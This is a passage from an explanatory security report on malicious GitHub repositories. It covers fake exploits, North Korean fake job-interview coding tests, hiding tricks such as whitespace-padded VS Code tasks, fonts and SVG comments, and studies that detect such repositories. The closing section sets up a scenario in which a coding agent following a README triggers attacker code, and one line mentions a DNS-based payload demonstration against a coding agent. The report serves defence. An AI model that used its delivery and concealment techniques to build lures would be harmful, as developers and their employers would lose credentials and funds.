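2. She tells pip to install the project's listed dependencies. It downloads frint, and then skytext because frint depends on it. Skytext is a wheel, so none of its code runs yet.
3. She starts the exploit. Python loads the compiled library from skytext, and the attacker's code runs for the first time. It checks that the exploit is running too, and does nothing otherwise, so a test of the package alone shows no malicious behaviour.
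4. The library unpacks several small scripts and changes her Python installation. The next time she starts any Python program, a hidden downloader starts as well.
5. The downloader fetches the trojan from Mapbox, a legitimate online map service where the attackers had stored it as map data. To anyone watching the network, the connection resembles ordinary use of Mapbox.

YesWeHack writes that the infection begins when the victim installs the dependencies, but according to its own analysis, the malicious code runs when the victim starts the exploit. A setting that blocks code from running during installation would therefore not have stopped ChocoPoC.

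The trojan collects passwords, cookies, autofill data and browsing history from Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox. It also looks for text files, Markdown documents and certain databases, and records command history, network settings and running programs. Researchers often keep notes on their customers' systems in plain text or Markdown, so those files may be more useful to an attacker than the passwords. The operator can also request other files by path.

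The seven known repositories came from three GitHub accounts:

| Published | Product with the vulnerability | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | FortiWeb | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| 8 December 2025 | React (React2Shell) | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| 31 December 2025 | MongoDB (MongoBleed) | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| 29 May 2026 | PAN-OS | frint, skytext |
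| 10 June 2026 | Ivanti Sentry | frint, skytext |
| 16 June 2026 | Check Point VPN | frint, skytext |
| 24 June 2026 | SP Page Builder for Joomla | frint, skytext |

YesWeHack prints the Check Point date as 2025, which must be a mistake, because frint didn't exist then. The packages changed between the two waves, but the malware shared so many details that the investigators are highly confident one attacker was behind both. They haven't named a group. Some of the trojan's commands are Spanish words, such as "hola" and "dormir", which is weak evidence of where its author comes from. The attacker seems to have published mainly through other people's compromised accounts, some with email addresses that appear to belong to students in Indonesia and Turkey.

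Nobody knows how many people ChocoPoC infected. Skytext had about 2,400 downloads, mostly on Linux, but a download doesn't prove an infection, and automated systems that copy or scan new packages also add to the count. Downloads of frint and skytext rose when new vulnerabilities and their exploits came out. They also jumped on 5 May, weeks before the earliest known repository that used these packages. That day, the US government's cybersecurity agency added a prominent Linux flaw called Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack. YesWeHack suspects an earlier wave of fake exploits for that flaw. If so, there were more malicious repositories than the seven already found.

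Downloads of slogsec peaked on 25 March, which YesWeHack links to a newly disclosed flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. But some of the downloads could have come from MDUT Extend, a Chinese community tool for testing databases that contained the malicious MongoBleed exploit, or from people investigating it. A Chinese researcher called Ch1ngg published an analysis of the exploit the day after the peak.

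The MDUT case is the clearest evidence that the attack can spread beyond the researchers who find the repository. Someone who used the tool could have run the malicious exploit without visiting the attacker's GitHub page. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, had warned of this risk after MUT-1244, saying that firms selling security tests are part of a supply chain that attackers can exploit (Alger, 2024, *Nearly 400,000 WordPress credentials stolen*).

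### A program to launch or a package to install

Webrat's victims have to unpack an archive and run a Windows program without having seen its source code, which should make a researcher hesitate. If they try the program against a test server, nothing happens to the server. A fake exploit that the security firm Uptycs found in 2023 also failed to demonstrate the vulnerability and hid a backdoor, according to *PoC Exploit* (Hegde and Malladi, 2023).

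ChocoPoC's victims don't have to do anything unusual, because most people install a project's dependencies without looking up each one. Its exploits work, unlike Webrat's, and its malware runs on both Linux and Windows.

ChocoPoC was more convincing than Webrat but took more work, because the attacker needed real exploit code for each new vulnerability and had to keep replacing packages and accounts. Once the investigators knew the package names frint and skytext, they searched the dependency lists in an archive of public exploit repositories and found two more malicious ones. PyPI can also disable every repository that relies on a package by removing that package, whereas GitHub has to find and remove each Webrat archive separately.

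### Beginners, professionals and criminals

Kaspersky believes that Webrat's operators targeted students and inexperienced professionals. It argues that any competent professional analyses exploits in an isolated environment without sensitive data, and that an experienced researcher would easily recognise Webrat, which is well documented and hadn't changed. Other sources describe a broader set of targets. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) names software developers and security administrators, while Help Net Security's *Budding infosec pros and aspiring cyber crooks targeted with fake PoC exploits* (2025) suggests that the operators may also have wanted to infect criminals looking for new exploits.

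Kaspersky's argument is plausible for Webrat, though it is based on the attack's design rather than a count of victims. It doesn't fit the other campaigns. The North Korean group chose its targets individually, and one of those it fooled ran a security company. Most of the MUT-1244 victims Datadog identified were security professionals. Vhora offers one reason in *Hold*, which he wrote for the security firm SonicWall after his team came across a malicious exploit. He says researchers are usually well equipped to handle such code, which can make them overconfident.

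Isolation is also harder to achieve than Kaspersky suggests. It protected Caceres, whose virtual machine had nothing worth stealing. But YesWeHack points out that isolated labs take effort to maintain and that researchers often have to test an exploit against systems on the internet. Those tests can put customer data, or a list of vulnerable targets, in the environment where the malicious code runs.

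## Fake job-interview repositories and the groups behind them

Hardly anyone goes looking for a programming test, so an attacker who uses a fake one has to find a developer, offer her a job and ask her to run the code. This takes more work than publishing a fake exploit and waiting for security researchers who are looking for exploits to find it. But the attacker can talk to the developer while she decides, and she may fear that she will lose the job if she refuses.

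North Korean groups posed as recruiters before they began using malicious repositories. Greig (2026), in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*, traces such campaigns to 2020, when they targeted job seekers in the defence industry. He also cites a 2022 Google warning that fake recruiters claiming to represent Disney, Google and Oracle had emailed 250 people at media, web hosting and software companies. In November 2023 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, exposed a campaign in which attackers delivered malware through the interview itself, and named it Contagious Interview.

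By 2025 fake job offers were so common in the cryptocurrency industry that applicants regularly checked whether recruiters might be working for North Korea, according to Reuters' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025). The 25 experts, victims and company representatives Reuters spoke to agreed that the problem was everywhere.

### An interview in January 2026

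Fake recruiters had targeted the security researcher François-Julien Alcaraz before. In January 2026, two more people contacted him on LinkedIn about a job. *Contagious Interview* (Alcaraz and Solanki, 2026) describes what followed and includes excerpts from a recording of the interview.

The two contacts provided a job listing and made the employer appear to have several staff. Developers are used to hearing from strangers on LinkedIn because real recruiters also use it. Other attackers use a real company's reputation. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) quotes security agencies as saying that the attackers often impersonate legitimate companies in AI, cryptocurrency or NFTs (a kind of digital collectible) and have also used recruiting services. A candidate who looks up the employer may therefore find a real business.

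The conversation then moved to a video call on Google Meet. Neither recruiter turned up. A third man ran the interview, showed his face briefly and kept his camera off for the rest of the half hour. Alcaraz and Solanki consider the switch a deliberate tactic that makes the attackers harder to identify and the company more convincing. It is also hard for a candidate to object, because recruiters at real companies often hand candidates over to an engineer.

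The test was a GitHub repository for a Japanese football shopping site. The interviewer kept urging Alcaraz to download it and run it on his own computer. With a take-home test, the pressure usually comes from a deadline, but the candidate can still ask a friend about the project or open it on a spare machine. On a live call, the interviewer is waiting, and a candidate who spends ten minutes reading configuration files may look unable to start a simple web application.

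After about thirty minutes, the interviewer arranged a second meeting to go through the repository again. Alcaraz and Solanki think he hoped Alcaraz would then run the code instead of just looking at it.

A real employer could easily have made the same request, since a company that hires web developers wants to know whether a candidate can get an unfamiliar application working and discuss it. Alcaraz and Solanki thought the test looked unsafe, especially because it involved running a web server on his own machine. That was a good reason for him to refuse, but most web developers run a local server every day and wouldn't find the request strange.

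The two researchers took the repository apart. If a candidate had done what the interviewer wanted, the infection would have gone like this:

1. She opens the project in VS Code and confirms that she trusts its authors. A folder-open task starts the application with the terminal hidden.
2. The application reads its configuration file, whose last line loads a file named after the jQuery library.
3. That file doesn't contain jQuery. It fetches JavaScript from a server on Vercel, a legitimate hosting service, and runs it.
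4. The new program sends the attacker the computer's name, its network hardware addresses and the version of its operating system. It contacts the attacker's server every five seconds and runs any JavaScript that the server sends back.

Alcaraz and Solanki write that the victim only has to open the folder, but they also show a trust prompt that she has to accept. A few weeks later, VS Code turned automatic tasks off by default, which would now stop the first step for most of its users. But the interviewer didn't need that step, because the other three would follow in the same way if the candidate started the application herself, as he kept asking her to.

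The attackers had probably used this fake shop before. Earlier changes to the repository contained the addresses of three other servers that had delivered the same kind of malware.

### Microsoft's three execution paths

The campaign that Microsoft described in February 2026 used similar repositories, built with Next.js, a popular web framework. According to Briefly's *Microsoft Warns Developers of Fake Next.js Job Repos Delivering In-Memory Malware*, the attackers put them on sites such as Bitbucket under names chosen to attract developers who were looking for work. OffSeq's *Developer-targeting campaign using malicious Next.js repositories* lists three execution paths, each of which begins with something a candidate would normally do during a test:

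- She opens the folder in VS Code and trusts it. A task fetches the attacker's code from Vercel.
- She starts the development server to see the website. This runs the altered jQuery file, which fetches the code.
- She starts the back end. A module there sends the machine's environment variables to the attacker, then fetches and runs code from his server.

Whichever path the developer triggers, the same two programs run. The first registers the machine with the attacker's server. The second then stays in contact with another server and carries out the tasks it receives. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft considered the use of several entry points leading to one outcome characteristic of the campaign.

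The football shop repository in Alcaraz's interview combined the first two paths. Its folder-open task started the application, which loaded the fake library. The task itself downloaded nothing.

### What the malware does

Japanese police found variants of five malware families on victims' devices, according to Greig. The table is based on descriptions by CyberMaterial, Recorded Future and TecnoAndroid's *WaterPlum*. The StoatWaffle entry also uses Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m*. A backdoor is a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a machine.

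| Malware | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTail | JavaScript infostealer and loader | Takes data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets, then brings in more malware |
| InvisibleFerret | Python backdoor | Lets the attacker control the machine, records keystrokes and sends out data |
| OtterCookie | Remote access trojan and infostealer, identified in December 2024 | Carries out the attacker's commands and steals data |
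| OtterCandy | Remote access trojan and infostealer | Combines functions of earlier families |
| StoatWaffle | Modular malware that runs in Node.js | Arrives in blockchain-themed VS Code projects and starts when the victim trusts the folder |

The attackers often use several of these programs on one machine. In the older version of the attack, BeaverTail stole what it could find quickly, then installed InvisibleFerret for longer-term access. The operators keep changing this arrangement. In September 2024, the security company Group-IB documented a version of BeaverTail that used a set of Python scripts called CivetQ to steal data (The Hacker News, 2024). In 2025, the German company HiSolutions described Tsunami-Framework, which is installed after InvisibleFerret and also steals browser and wallet data. It included an unfinished component for building a botnet, a network of infected machines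 under one operator's control. The Hacker News (2025) covered Tsunami-Framework in an article about a fourth version of OtterCookie, which can detect virtual machines.

Because of these changes, the name of the first malware found on a machine is little help in working out what the attackers took. The agencies that investigated the group list identity documents among the stolen data, along with the passwords, keystrokes and wallet keys that such malware usually takes. Images of these documents are an unusual target for malware used mostly to steal money, but North Korea has a use for them in a separate scheme that places its workers in foreign companies.

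Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* analyses a March 2026 version of the DEV#POPPER trojan that lets several operators work on one machine at once, each with a separate list of commands. The trojan avoids cloud sandboxes and the automated systems that build and test code, and runs only on developers' own computers. A company that scans projects by running them on its build servers would miss it. The trojan also inserts code into programs such as VS Code, Cursor, Discord and GitHub Desktop, so deleting the test project doesn't remove the infection.

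### From one developer's repositories to the next victim

Trend Micro found two ways in which an infected developer's own repositories can infect other people.

The first requires no further work from the attackers. A developer keeps the test project, or reuses part of it, and uploads it to her GitHub account. The upload includes the malicious task in the `.vscode` folder, which most file browsers hide. When a colleague clones her repository and opens it, VS Code asks whether he trusts the authors. He knows her and has good reason to trust her, so he says yes.

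Trend Micro says the task then runs automatically, but VS Code's new default for automatic tasks has weakened this route considerably.

In the second method, an operator uses remote access to the developer's machine to add JavaScript to her projects, usually at the end of a configuration file. A script then replaces her latest commit (a recorded change to the project) with one that contains the added code but has the same author, date and message, so it looks like an ordinary change in the project's history. VS Code's settings don't stop the code from running, because it runs when someone builds or starts the project, whichever editor they use.

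The added JavaScript is a loader that reads a transaction on a public blockchain to find a second transaction, which contains the encrypted payload. Nobody can delete a blockchain transaction, so the payload can't be removed after a complaint the way a malicious file on a web host can. The attackers can also post a new transaction that points to different malware, and every infected repository will then deliver that instead.

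In late March 2026 Trend Micro searched public code-hosting sites and found:

- more than 750 repositories with the loader
- 523 malicious VS Code task files, of which 131 launched a payload disguised as a font or image
- at least 101 repositories that contained the script for replacing commits

These counts don't measure the number of victims, because some of the 750 repositories belong to the attackers and one infected developer may own several of the others. The search also missed private repositories and any that their owners had already cleaned. The 101 repositories with the script are the best evidence that attackers altered other people's projects, because Trend Micro treats the script as direct proof of remote access to a developer's machine.

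Some of the altered repositories belonged to well-known organisations. Between 31 January and 3 February 2026, at least five repositories of DataStax, a database company, contained the malicious code. On 2 March, in one automated burst, attackers altered all four repositories of Neutralinojs, a framework for desktop applications with 8,400 stars on GitHub. They backdated the changes by between 5 and 35 days. OpenSourceMalware's team found the changes three days after the attack and helped clean up. Trend Micro suspects that the attackers got in by first infecting a contributor through a fake interview, which fits the evidence, but it can't confirm this.

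A developer who has never answered a recruiter can still get the malware from a colleague who did. Trend Micro compares this spread to that of a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine. The comparison is slightly overstated, because each new infection still needs human help. Either a developer uploads the task file and someone else trusts it, or an operator with access to the developer's machine alters her projects.

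### What seven agencies found

On 18 September 2026, agencies from four countries published a joint advisory on the group, which they call WaterPlum. The agencies were Japan's National Police Agency and National Cybersecurity Office, the FBI and the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, Australia's cyber security centre, and Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services. Japan's National Police Agency (2026) said the findings came from its own investigators, regional police forces and private companies that had shared information.

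The agencies estimate that between about December 2025 and July 2026, WaterPlum infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. It took money or login details from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets, and at least 1.7 billion yen (about $10.7 million) in cryptocurrency went to North Korea.

The first of these figures covers more than repositories. ITPro's *Freelance tech pros beware* reports that the attackers gave some victims a coding assignment and told others to fix a supposed error in the video-call software. The second group could have been infected without opening a code project, so the number of devices infected through repositories may be well below 30,000.

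The number of wallets doesn't show how many people lost money either, because it includes wallets for which the attackers obtained only the login details. The $10.7 million may not all be stolen. Jiji Press' *N. Korean Hacker Group behind Crypto Thefts across 100 Countries* reports that this amount reached accounts the group controlled, and that investigators believe much of it came from compromised accounts.

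The true losses could be higher than the agencies' eight-month total, which they gave as a minimum. Greig mentions a similar campaign that incident responders uncovered in April 2026, in which attackers used the same malware to steal up to $12 million, mainly from blockchain developers they had approached on LinkedIn. That is more than the agencies' total, but the two figures shouldn't be added together because it isn't clear how far the investigations overlap.

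iProUP's *Hackers norcoreanos usan falsas ofertas laborales robar u$s10,71 millones* describes an earlier investigation in which someone spent 22 months inside the group's servers and identified 1,640 victims in 57 countries. iProUP points out that the official count is about 18 times higher. However, the official count is of devices, and one victim can own several, so the difference doesn't show that the campaign grew 18-fold.

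These figures exclude the cost to employers. Greig reports that the attackers sometimes kept their access to a victim's machine, hoping the victim would join another technology company whose systems they could then enter. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft. A job seeker who ran a malicious test on her own laptop and found nothing missing could therefore still give the attackers a way into an employer that had no part in the interview.

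### Fake employers and fake employees

North Korea also has IT workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities and send their earnings home. ESET, a Slovak security company, notes that the FBI dates this scheme to at least April 2017. When Unit 42 exposed Contagious Interview in 2023, it named the IT-worker activity Wagemole and treated it as a separate campaign. In January 2026, The Hacker News still described the two as separate but complementary.

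Japan's police and the FBI assess that WaterPlum and some of the IT workers operate under the same office, the 313 General Bureau. The bureau belongs to the Munitions Industry Department, which reports to the Central Committee of North Korea's ruling party. Starks quotes the agencies as saying that some WaterPlum members also work as IT workers and build web systems for clients.

Part of the evidence is that WaterPlum members and IT workers used the same IP addresses to access laptop farms, use freelance marketplaces and apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. A laptop farm is a place, often a paid helper's home, that houses computers supplied by employers. Workers abroad control the computers remotely, so someone in North Korea or China appears to log in from Japan or the United States. One shared IP address would prove little, because unrelated people may use the same VPN,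 a service that hides where a connection comes from. Repeated overlaps across all three activities are harder to explain as coincidence.

This year Japan dismantled a laptop farm for the first time. In September US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

An IT worker needs a convincing person to impersonate, and a developer with real work experience is ideal. Greig reports that North Koreans have used identity documents stolen from interview victims to get jobs elsewhere, so a candidate with no cryptocurrency to lose may still find that someone is working under her name. Nick Tausek of the security company Swimlane told ITPro that the fake interviews and the IT worker scheme can help each other, because stolen identities help the workers get hired and the workers' access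 then creates more opportunities for theft.

iProUP gives an example of how an application can go wrong for them. In May 2025 a suspected North Korean applied for an engineering job at bitFlyer, a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange, with a stolen CV. He refused to relocate, wanted his salary in cryptocurrency and seemed to read his answers from a second screen. The company didn't hire him. Others got further. The agencies describe one IT worker who extorted a company over payment and published its source code, and another who defaced a client's website and took it offline.

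Reports on the advisory disagree about who disguised their faces on video calls. Greig says IT workers used AI face-swapping software when they interviewed for jobs. TecnoAndroid says WaterPlum's fake interviewers used it, then switched off their cameras and blamed a bad connection. Alcaraz's interviewer also switched his camera off early, which fits TecnoAndroid's version, but many honest people do the same. Both reports could be right if some of the same people work on both schemes.

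### Who is behind the repositories

Security companies use about a dozen names for this group or its activity. *PurpleBravo Attack Campaign* lists many of them, and Vulners' *North Korean Hackers Are Turning Developer Tools Into Malware Delivery Channels* adds HexagonalRodent.

| Name | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| Contagious Interview, CL-STA-0240 | Unit 42 |
| DeceptiveDevelopment | ESET |
| PurpleBravo | Recorded Future |
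| Void Dokkaebi | Trend Micro |
| WaterPlum | NTT Security Japan and the seven agencies |
| Famous Chollima, Tenacious Pungsan, UNC5342, HexagonalRodent, DEV#POPPER, Gwisin Gang | Other companies and researchers |

These names aren't exact synonyms, because each company groups attacks according to the evidence it has and may draw the boundaries differently. Unit 42 coined Contagious Interview as the name of a campaign, but the agencies use it as another name for the group. DEV#POPPER is also the name of a trojan. Koike's *OtterCandy, malware used by WaterPlum* divides the group into several clusters and attributes a second campaign, ClickFake Interview, to it. Trend Micro found 60 source files with a slightly different loader and couldn't tell whether the attackers had updated their tools or a separate team had modified them.

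The evidence for a North Korean connection has strengthened over time. In 2023 Unit 42 attributed Contagious Interview to a North Korean state-sponsored attacker with moderate confidence. ESET later placed it within the Lazarus Group, the best-known North Korean hacking group, but analysts distinguish it from Operation Dream Job, another long-running North Korean hacking campaign. The Hacker News reported in January that PurpleBravo's operators managed some of their servers from Chinese IP addresses and through Astrill VPN, which North Korean attackers have often used. This suggests a North Korean link, but other people can use the same VPN.

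The September advisory is the strongest attribution so far. The agencies named a specific government office, and the Japanese police had examined victims' devices and dismantled a laptop farm. However, their assessment covers the group as a whole and doesn't establish who made any particular repository.

In February, Microsoft didn't name an attacker and said only that the campaign was consistent with a broader set of threats that use job-themed lures. There are reasons to suspect WaterPlum. The repositories closely resemble the one from Alcaraz's interview, which he and Solanki link to North Korea, including the fake jQuery file and the server on Vercel. Malpedia, an online malware catalogue, also lists Microsoft's report, *Developer-targeting campaign using malicious Next.js repositories* (2026), under StoatWaffle, which the agencies associate with WaterPlum. But the catalogue entry doesn't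 identify who used the malware, and another criminal could have copied the design from any repository he found, so Microsoft's caution was reasonable.

The email security company Proofpoint tracks another campaign separately as UNK_DeadDrop. WireByte's *North Korea Linked Group Targets Developers with Fake Job Offers* (2026) reports that the campaign's operators sent more than 250 emails to developers at almost 100 organisations in April and May 2026. The emails offered a job or asked for a code review, and led to malicious repositories. The goal was again to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. Researchers suspect a North Korean group because the campaign resembles Contagious Interview, but this resemblance is much weaker evidence than the agencies have for WaterPlum.

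The code-review emails could also reach developers who would ignore a recruiter. A developer who isn't looking for a job has no reason to take a stranger's programming test, but reviewing code is already part of her work. She would probably do it on her work computer, where she is logged in to her employer's systems.

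## Why reading the code often fails to reveal the attack

People are usually advised, with good reason, to read a stranger's project before running it. Doing so saved the researchers at YesWeHack from ChocoPoC, but they had to take apart a compiled library two packages away from the exploit, and few people have the time or skill for that. Job seekers may not look closely at all because, as Microsoft points out, they are under time pressure and tend to trust the hiring process.

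Even a patient reader can miss the attack. The malicious code may be outside the visible part of the window, or in a file the reader has no reason to open. It may also not be in the repository, because a package manager or a server supplies it later.

### Commands pushed off the screen

Code editors often show only the part of a long line that fits in the window. In the Contagious Interview campaign, attackers used whitespace to hide commands in VS Code task files, according to SecuriTricks' *Tracking the VS Code Tasks Infection Vector* (2026). If the Tidewatch task printed its greeting and then, after a long run of spaces, started a second program, a developer reading the file would see only the greeting.

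This is the easiest kind of concealment to defeat. A horizontal scroll bar on a file that appears to contain only ten short lines is a clue, and turning on line wrapping brings the hidden text into view. The trick also works only against people reading the file on a screen, because a program that searches the file reads each line in full.

### Code disguised as a font or a picture

Many web projects include their own fonts. Reviewers skip them because a font opened in a text editor looks like meaningless characters. OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview “Fake Font” Abuses VS Code Tasks* describes 17 repositories that took advantage of this, with 11 variants of the attack. The fonts were really JavaScript files that a VS Code task ran, and the attack eventually installed the InvisibleFerret backdoor, according to SC Media's *VS Code exploited once again in new Contagious Interview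 campaign variant*.

The disguise works because people judge a file by its name, but Node.js can run JavaScript from a file with a font's extension. A suspicious reviewer could open the file and find readable code instead of binary data. The task file is a better place to look, since a legitimate project has no reason to run a font as a program. OpenSourceMalware also reported an interview repository with a fake spelling dictionary, another file that few people would read.

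In July 2026 Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, reported a subtler version. The attackers posted a fake job in Elastic's community chat and sent interested developers a coding test. According to The Hacker News (2026), the project worked normally and included a folder of national flags as SVG images.

An SVG image is a text file that describes shapes. It can contain comments, which the browser ignores when it draws the picture. The attackers encoded the payload, cut it into fragments and spread them across the comments in the flag files, so the flags still displayed normally. According to the security company Securonix, a helper script in the project put the fragments back together and ran the result. Anyone who started the project got malware resembling OtterCookie.

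Elastic Security Labs reported that no antivirus vendor detected it. This may be because a scanner that checks one file at a time finds only a picture with some odd text in it.

The weak point was the helper script, which had to be ordinary code. A web application normally passes a flag image to the browser and has no need to read or run the text inside it. Gridinsoft's *OTTERCOOKIE Malware Hides in SVG Files in Fake Coding Tests* recommends looking inside an SVG file whenever the project's code reads it, and checking the scripts in `package.json` and the files that start the server before installing anything. It also warns that a working interface doesn't show that a project is safe. Checking the code that loads a file also suits the fake fonts. Looking for whatever starts the payload means reading far fewer files than looking for the payload itself.

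### A malicious dependency

The only sign of the trojan in a ChocoPoC repository was a package name. A reviewer could still have noticed that the package was new and unfamiliar, as YesWeHack's researchers did.

Reading every dependency is rarely practical. The source code linked from a package's page can differ from the files the registry delivers, so a reviewer has to download the package itself, without installing it, and read that. Many projects also accept a range of versions, so someone who reads version 2.1 may install version 2.2 the next day.

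### Code that arrives at run time

*How security professionals are being attacked* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) describes a fake exploit for BlueKeep, a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop service. One line contained text in base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When the user ran the exploit, it decoded that text into a second script. The second script downloaded the Houdini malware as text from Pastebin, a site for sharing text, then saved it as a Windows script and ran it.

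A reviewer who couldn't decode the line would still have had reason to worry, because the program turned a block of unreadable text into code and ran it. The contact with Pastebin was also suspicious, because an exploit should connect to the system its user wants to test, and its author can't know in advance which system that will be.

Web projects are harder to judge by this rule because they have many legitimate reasons to contact outside services. A reviewer can still look for code that the project downloads and then runs, as in some of the VS Code tasks that Trend Micro examined. Visiting the address proves little, because the server can change its reply. The connection also may not look like a download. One demonstration against a coding agent fetched its payload through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses.

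### The Leiden study

The BlueKeep case comes from the first large attempt to count malicious exploits on GitHub. In April 2022 El Yadmani and his colleagues at Leiden University collected 47,313 repositories with exploits for vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2021. They judged 4,893 of them, or 10.3%, to be malicious. Nobody could read that many projects by hand, so they searched for three signals:

- **Known bad addresses.** They extracted numerical internet addresses from the files and compared them with public blocklists. They also checked some of them with VirusTotal and AbuseIPDB, a database of addresses that people have reported for abuse.
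- **Malicious Windows programs.** They looked up each program in VirusTotal and discounted a warning if it related to the vulnerability that the repository claimed to exploit.
- **Obfuscated code.** They decoded text in base64 and hexadecimal, another common encoding, and looked for hidden instructions or addresses.

The addresses caused most of the problems. A legitimate exploit may contain one in a comment, a help message or an example, and the search couldn't distinguish these from addresses that the program contacted. At most 1,517 of the 4,893 repositories contained malicious programs or obfuscated code, so more than two-thirds were on the list only because of an address.

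In a June 2023 revision, El Yadmani and colleagues excluded known hacking tools and checked how the code used the addresses. This reduced the count to 899 of 47,285 repositories, or 1.9%, which replaces the original figure of 10.3%.

The search checked only Windows programs, so it could miss Linux malware, and it couldn't decode encrypted payloads. An address that once delivered malware may have dropped off the blocklists by the time anyone checked it. The search could also miss a plain-text command that downloads code from a named website, because such a command contains no numerical address or obfuscation. A malicious dependency may appear only as an ordinary package name.

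Both percentages are shares of repositories, not infection rates, because the study has no data on how many people ran the code. Many of the repositories were copies, which GitHub calls forks. All 41 repositories with hits in the hexadecimal search were connected with one project, Curtis Brazzell's decoy exploit. When the Leiden group later removed duplicates from its April 2022 collection, only 9,392 repositories remained. Robin The confirmed in a larger collection that most such repositories are forks (*Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, 2026).

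The repositories also vary in popularity. At least three-quarters had no stars and no forks, whether or not the search had marked them as malicious. Many may never have had a user, while a single well-promoted repository can infect many people, as happened with MUT-1244. The 1.9% figure is therefore not a tester's chance of infection when she picks an exploit from a search page, and the study gives no way to work out that chance.

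In one of its cases, a prominent European security company published an exploit repository that contained a malicious Windows program. The company later deleted the program, but it remained in an earlier fork of the repository. Security professionals had apparently failed to recognise the malware and had passed it on under a trusted name.

### SecurePoC

The same researchers presented an improved search tool, SecurePoC, at the USENIX WOOT conference in August 2025. It looks for web addresses as well as IP addresses, finds programs for Linux and macOS, and is designed to ignore addresses in comments and help messages. It then looks up the programs and addresses in VirusTotal or AbuseIPDB and gives the analyst a list of what it found and where.

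El Yadmani and colleagues ran it on their collection of 20,423 distinct repositories. It processed 19,761 of them in about six hours (the rest were too large or took too long) and found at least one of its indicators in 5,874. To measure its accuracy, an experienced analyst examined a random sample of 367 of those repositories:

| Indicator | Found in the sample | Correctly identified | Flagged by VirusTotal | Confirmed as malicious |
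|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | 375 | 375 | 172 | 16 |
| Web addresses | 1,680 | 1,680 | 109 | 27 |
| Numerical addresses | 160 | 118 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Base64 text | 32 | 25 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Hexadecimal text | 140 | 73 | Not assessed | Not assessed |

"Correctly identified" means only that SecurePoC got the item's type right. For example, all 42 mistakes among the numerical addresses were version numbers. The last two columns better show how hard the problem is. VirusTotal flagged something in 101 repositories, but the analyst could confirm only 33 of them as malicious. Many of the remaining warnings concerned hacking tools or exploits that did what they were supposed to do.

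Those 33 made up about 10.5% of the sampled repositories with a program or web address. The researchers applied that share to all 4,839 such repositories to estimate that the whole collection contains 508 malicious ones. They consider this a lower bound because they didn't check for malicious programs and addresses that VirusTotal had missed, and they left out numerical addresses and encoded text.

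The analyst also read 100 repositories in which SecurePoC had found nothing. None was malicious, although three contained encoded material that the tool should have detected. However, a sample of 100 is too small to rule out that up to about 3% of such repositories are malicious, which would mean roughly 400 more among the nearly 14,000 without an indicator.

Researchers at Datadog then tried SecurePoC on the 49 repositories they had linked to MUT-1244. In a 45,000-line script where the attacker had hidden a command, the tool missed the command but pointed to some harmless encoded text and gave the file's length, which the Datadog researchers thought would make any analyst suspicious. It also flagged the binary files that contained malicious commands and decoded the payload the attacker had added to a genuine exploit. El Yadmani and colleagues report no result for MUT-1244's other hiding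 place, an npm dependency, which none of SecurePoC's indicators covers.

SecurePoC mainly saves analysts time. Half the repositories had more than 414 lines to read, but the median number of suspicious indicators was two, which an analyst can check far more quickly than a whole project. The number of projects also keeps growing. VulnCheck reviewed about 20,000 public exploits in 2025 and had assessed close to 18,000 in 2026 with more than a third of the year left.

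The researchers stress that SecurePoC helps an analyst choose what to examine first but does not determine whether a repository is malicious. An empty list therefore doesn't prove that a repository is safe, and neither does the repository's age. The group first reported its findings to GitHub in October 2022, and by March 2025 GitHub had removed only five of the repositories in the collection for breaking its terms of service. The researchers don't know whether their report contributed to those removals.

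### What a repository contains and what it causes to run

Developers can judge what a repository contains by reading it, by eye or with a tool like SecurePoC, but their safety depends on what it causes to run. Reading catches many attacks because the two often match. However, a repository can trigger malicious code stored elsewhere, and malicious code in the repository may never run.

Reading a repository, however thoroughly, cannot reveal malicious code that is later added to one of its dependencies. Suppose two developers download identical copies of the Tidewatch repository and read every line. One installs it on Monday. That night, the owner of a package Tidewatch depends on publishes a malicious version, and the other developer's install fetches it on Tuesday. Only the second developer is infected, although both read the same files and neither overlooked anything.

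A repository can contain malware that never runs. Malware disguised as a font file, for example, does nothing if the developer's editor blocks the task that would start it.

An alternative to reading the code is to run the project in an isolated environment and watch what it does. El Yadmani and colleagues considered this for their collection but found it impractical on a large scale. The exploits use many programming languages, expect different instructions from the user and attack different systems, so no single test environment could run a representative selection of them. The servers that supplied the malware for older exploits may also be gone, in which case a test run would show nothing.

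A developer checking a single project avoids the problem of scale, but a test run still shows her only what happened during that run. Both ChocoPoC and the malware in the February campaign Microsoft described could appear harmless in a test. She can learn more from the files by tracing what each setup command starts, and what those programs start in turn, until she reaches a package she hasn't read or a server whose reply she can't predict.

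## Handing the setup to a coding agent: which parts of the attack carry over

A coding agent is much faster than a person at tracing what a setup command starts. But a developer who asks an agent to get a project running hasn't asked for this, and the agent's quickest way to do what she wants is to follow the README.

### One interview test, set up twice

Suppose a fake recruiter sends the developer a malicious version of Tidewatch and gives her a day to get it running and suggest an improvement. The attacker has built in three execution triggers of the kind found in real interview repositories. The first is a folder-open task, and the second is an npm dependency with malicious code that runs when the application loads it. The third is a back-end module that, when the application's server starts, sends her environment variables to the attacker's server and runs whatever code it returns.

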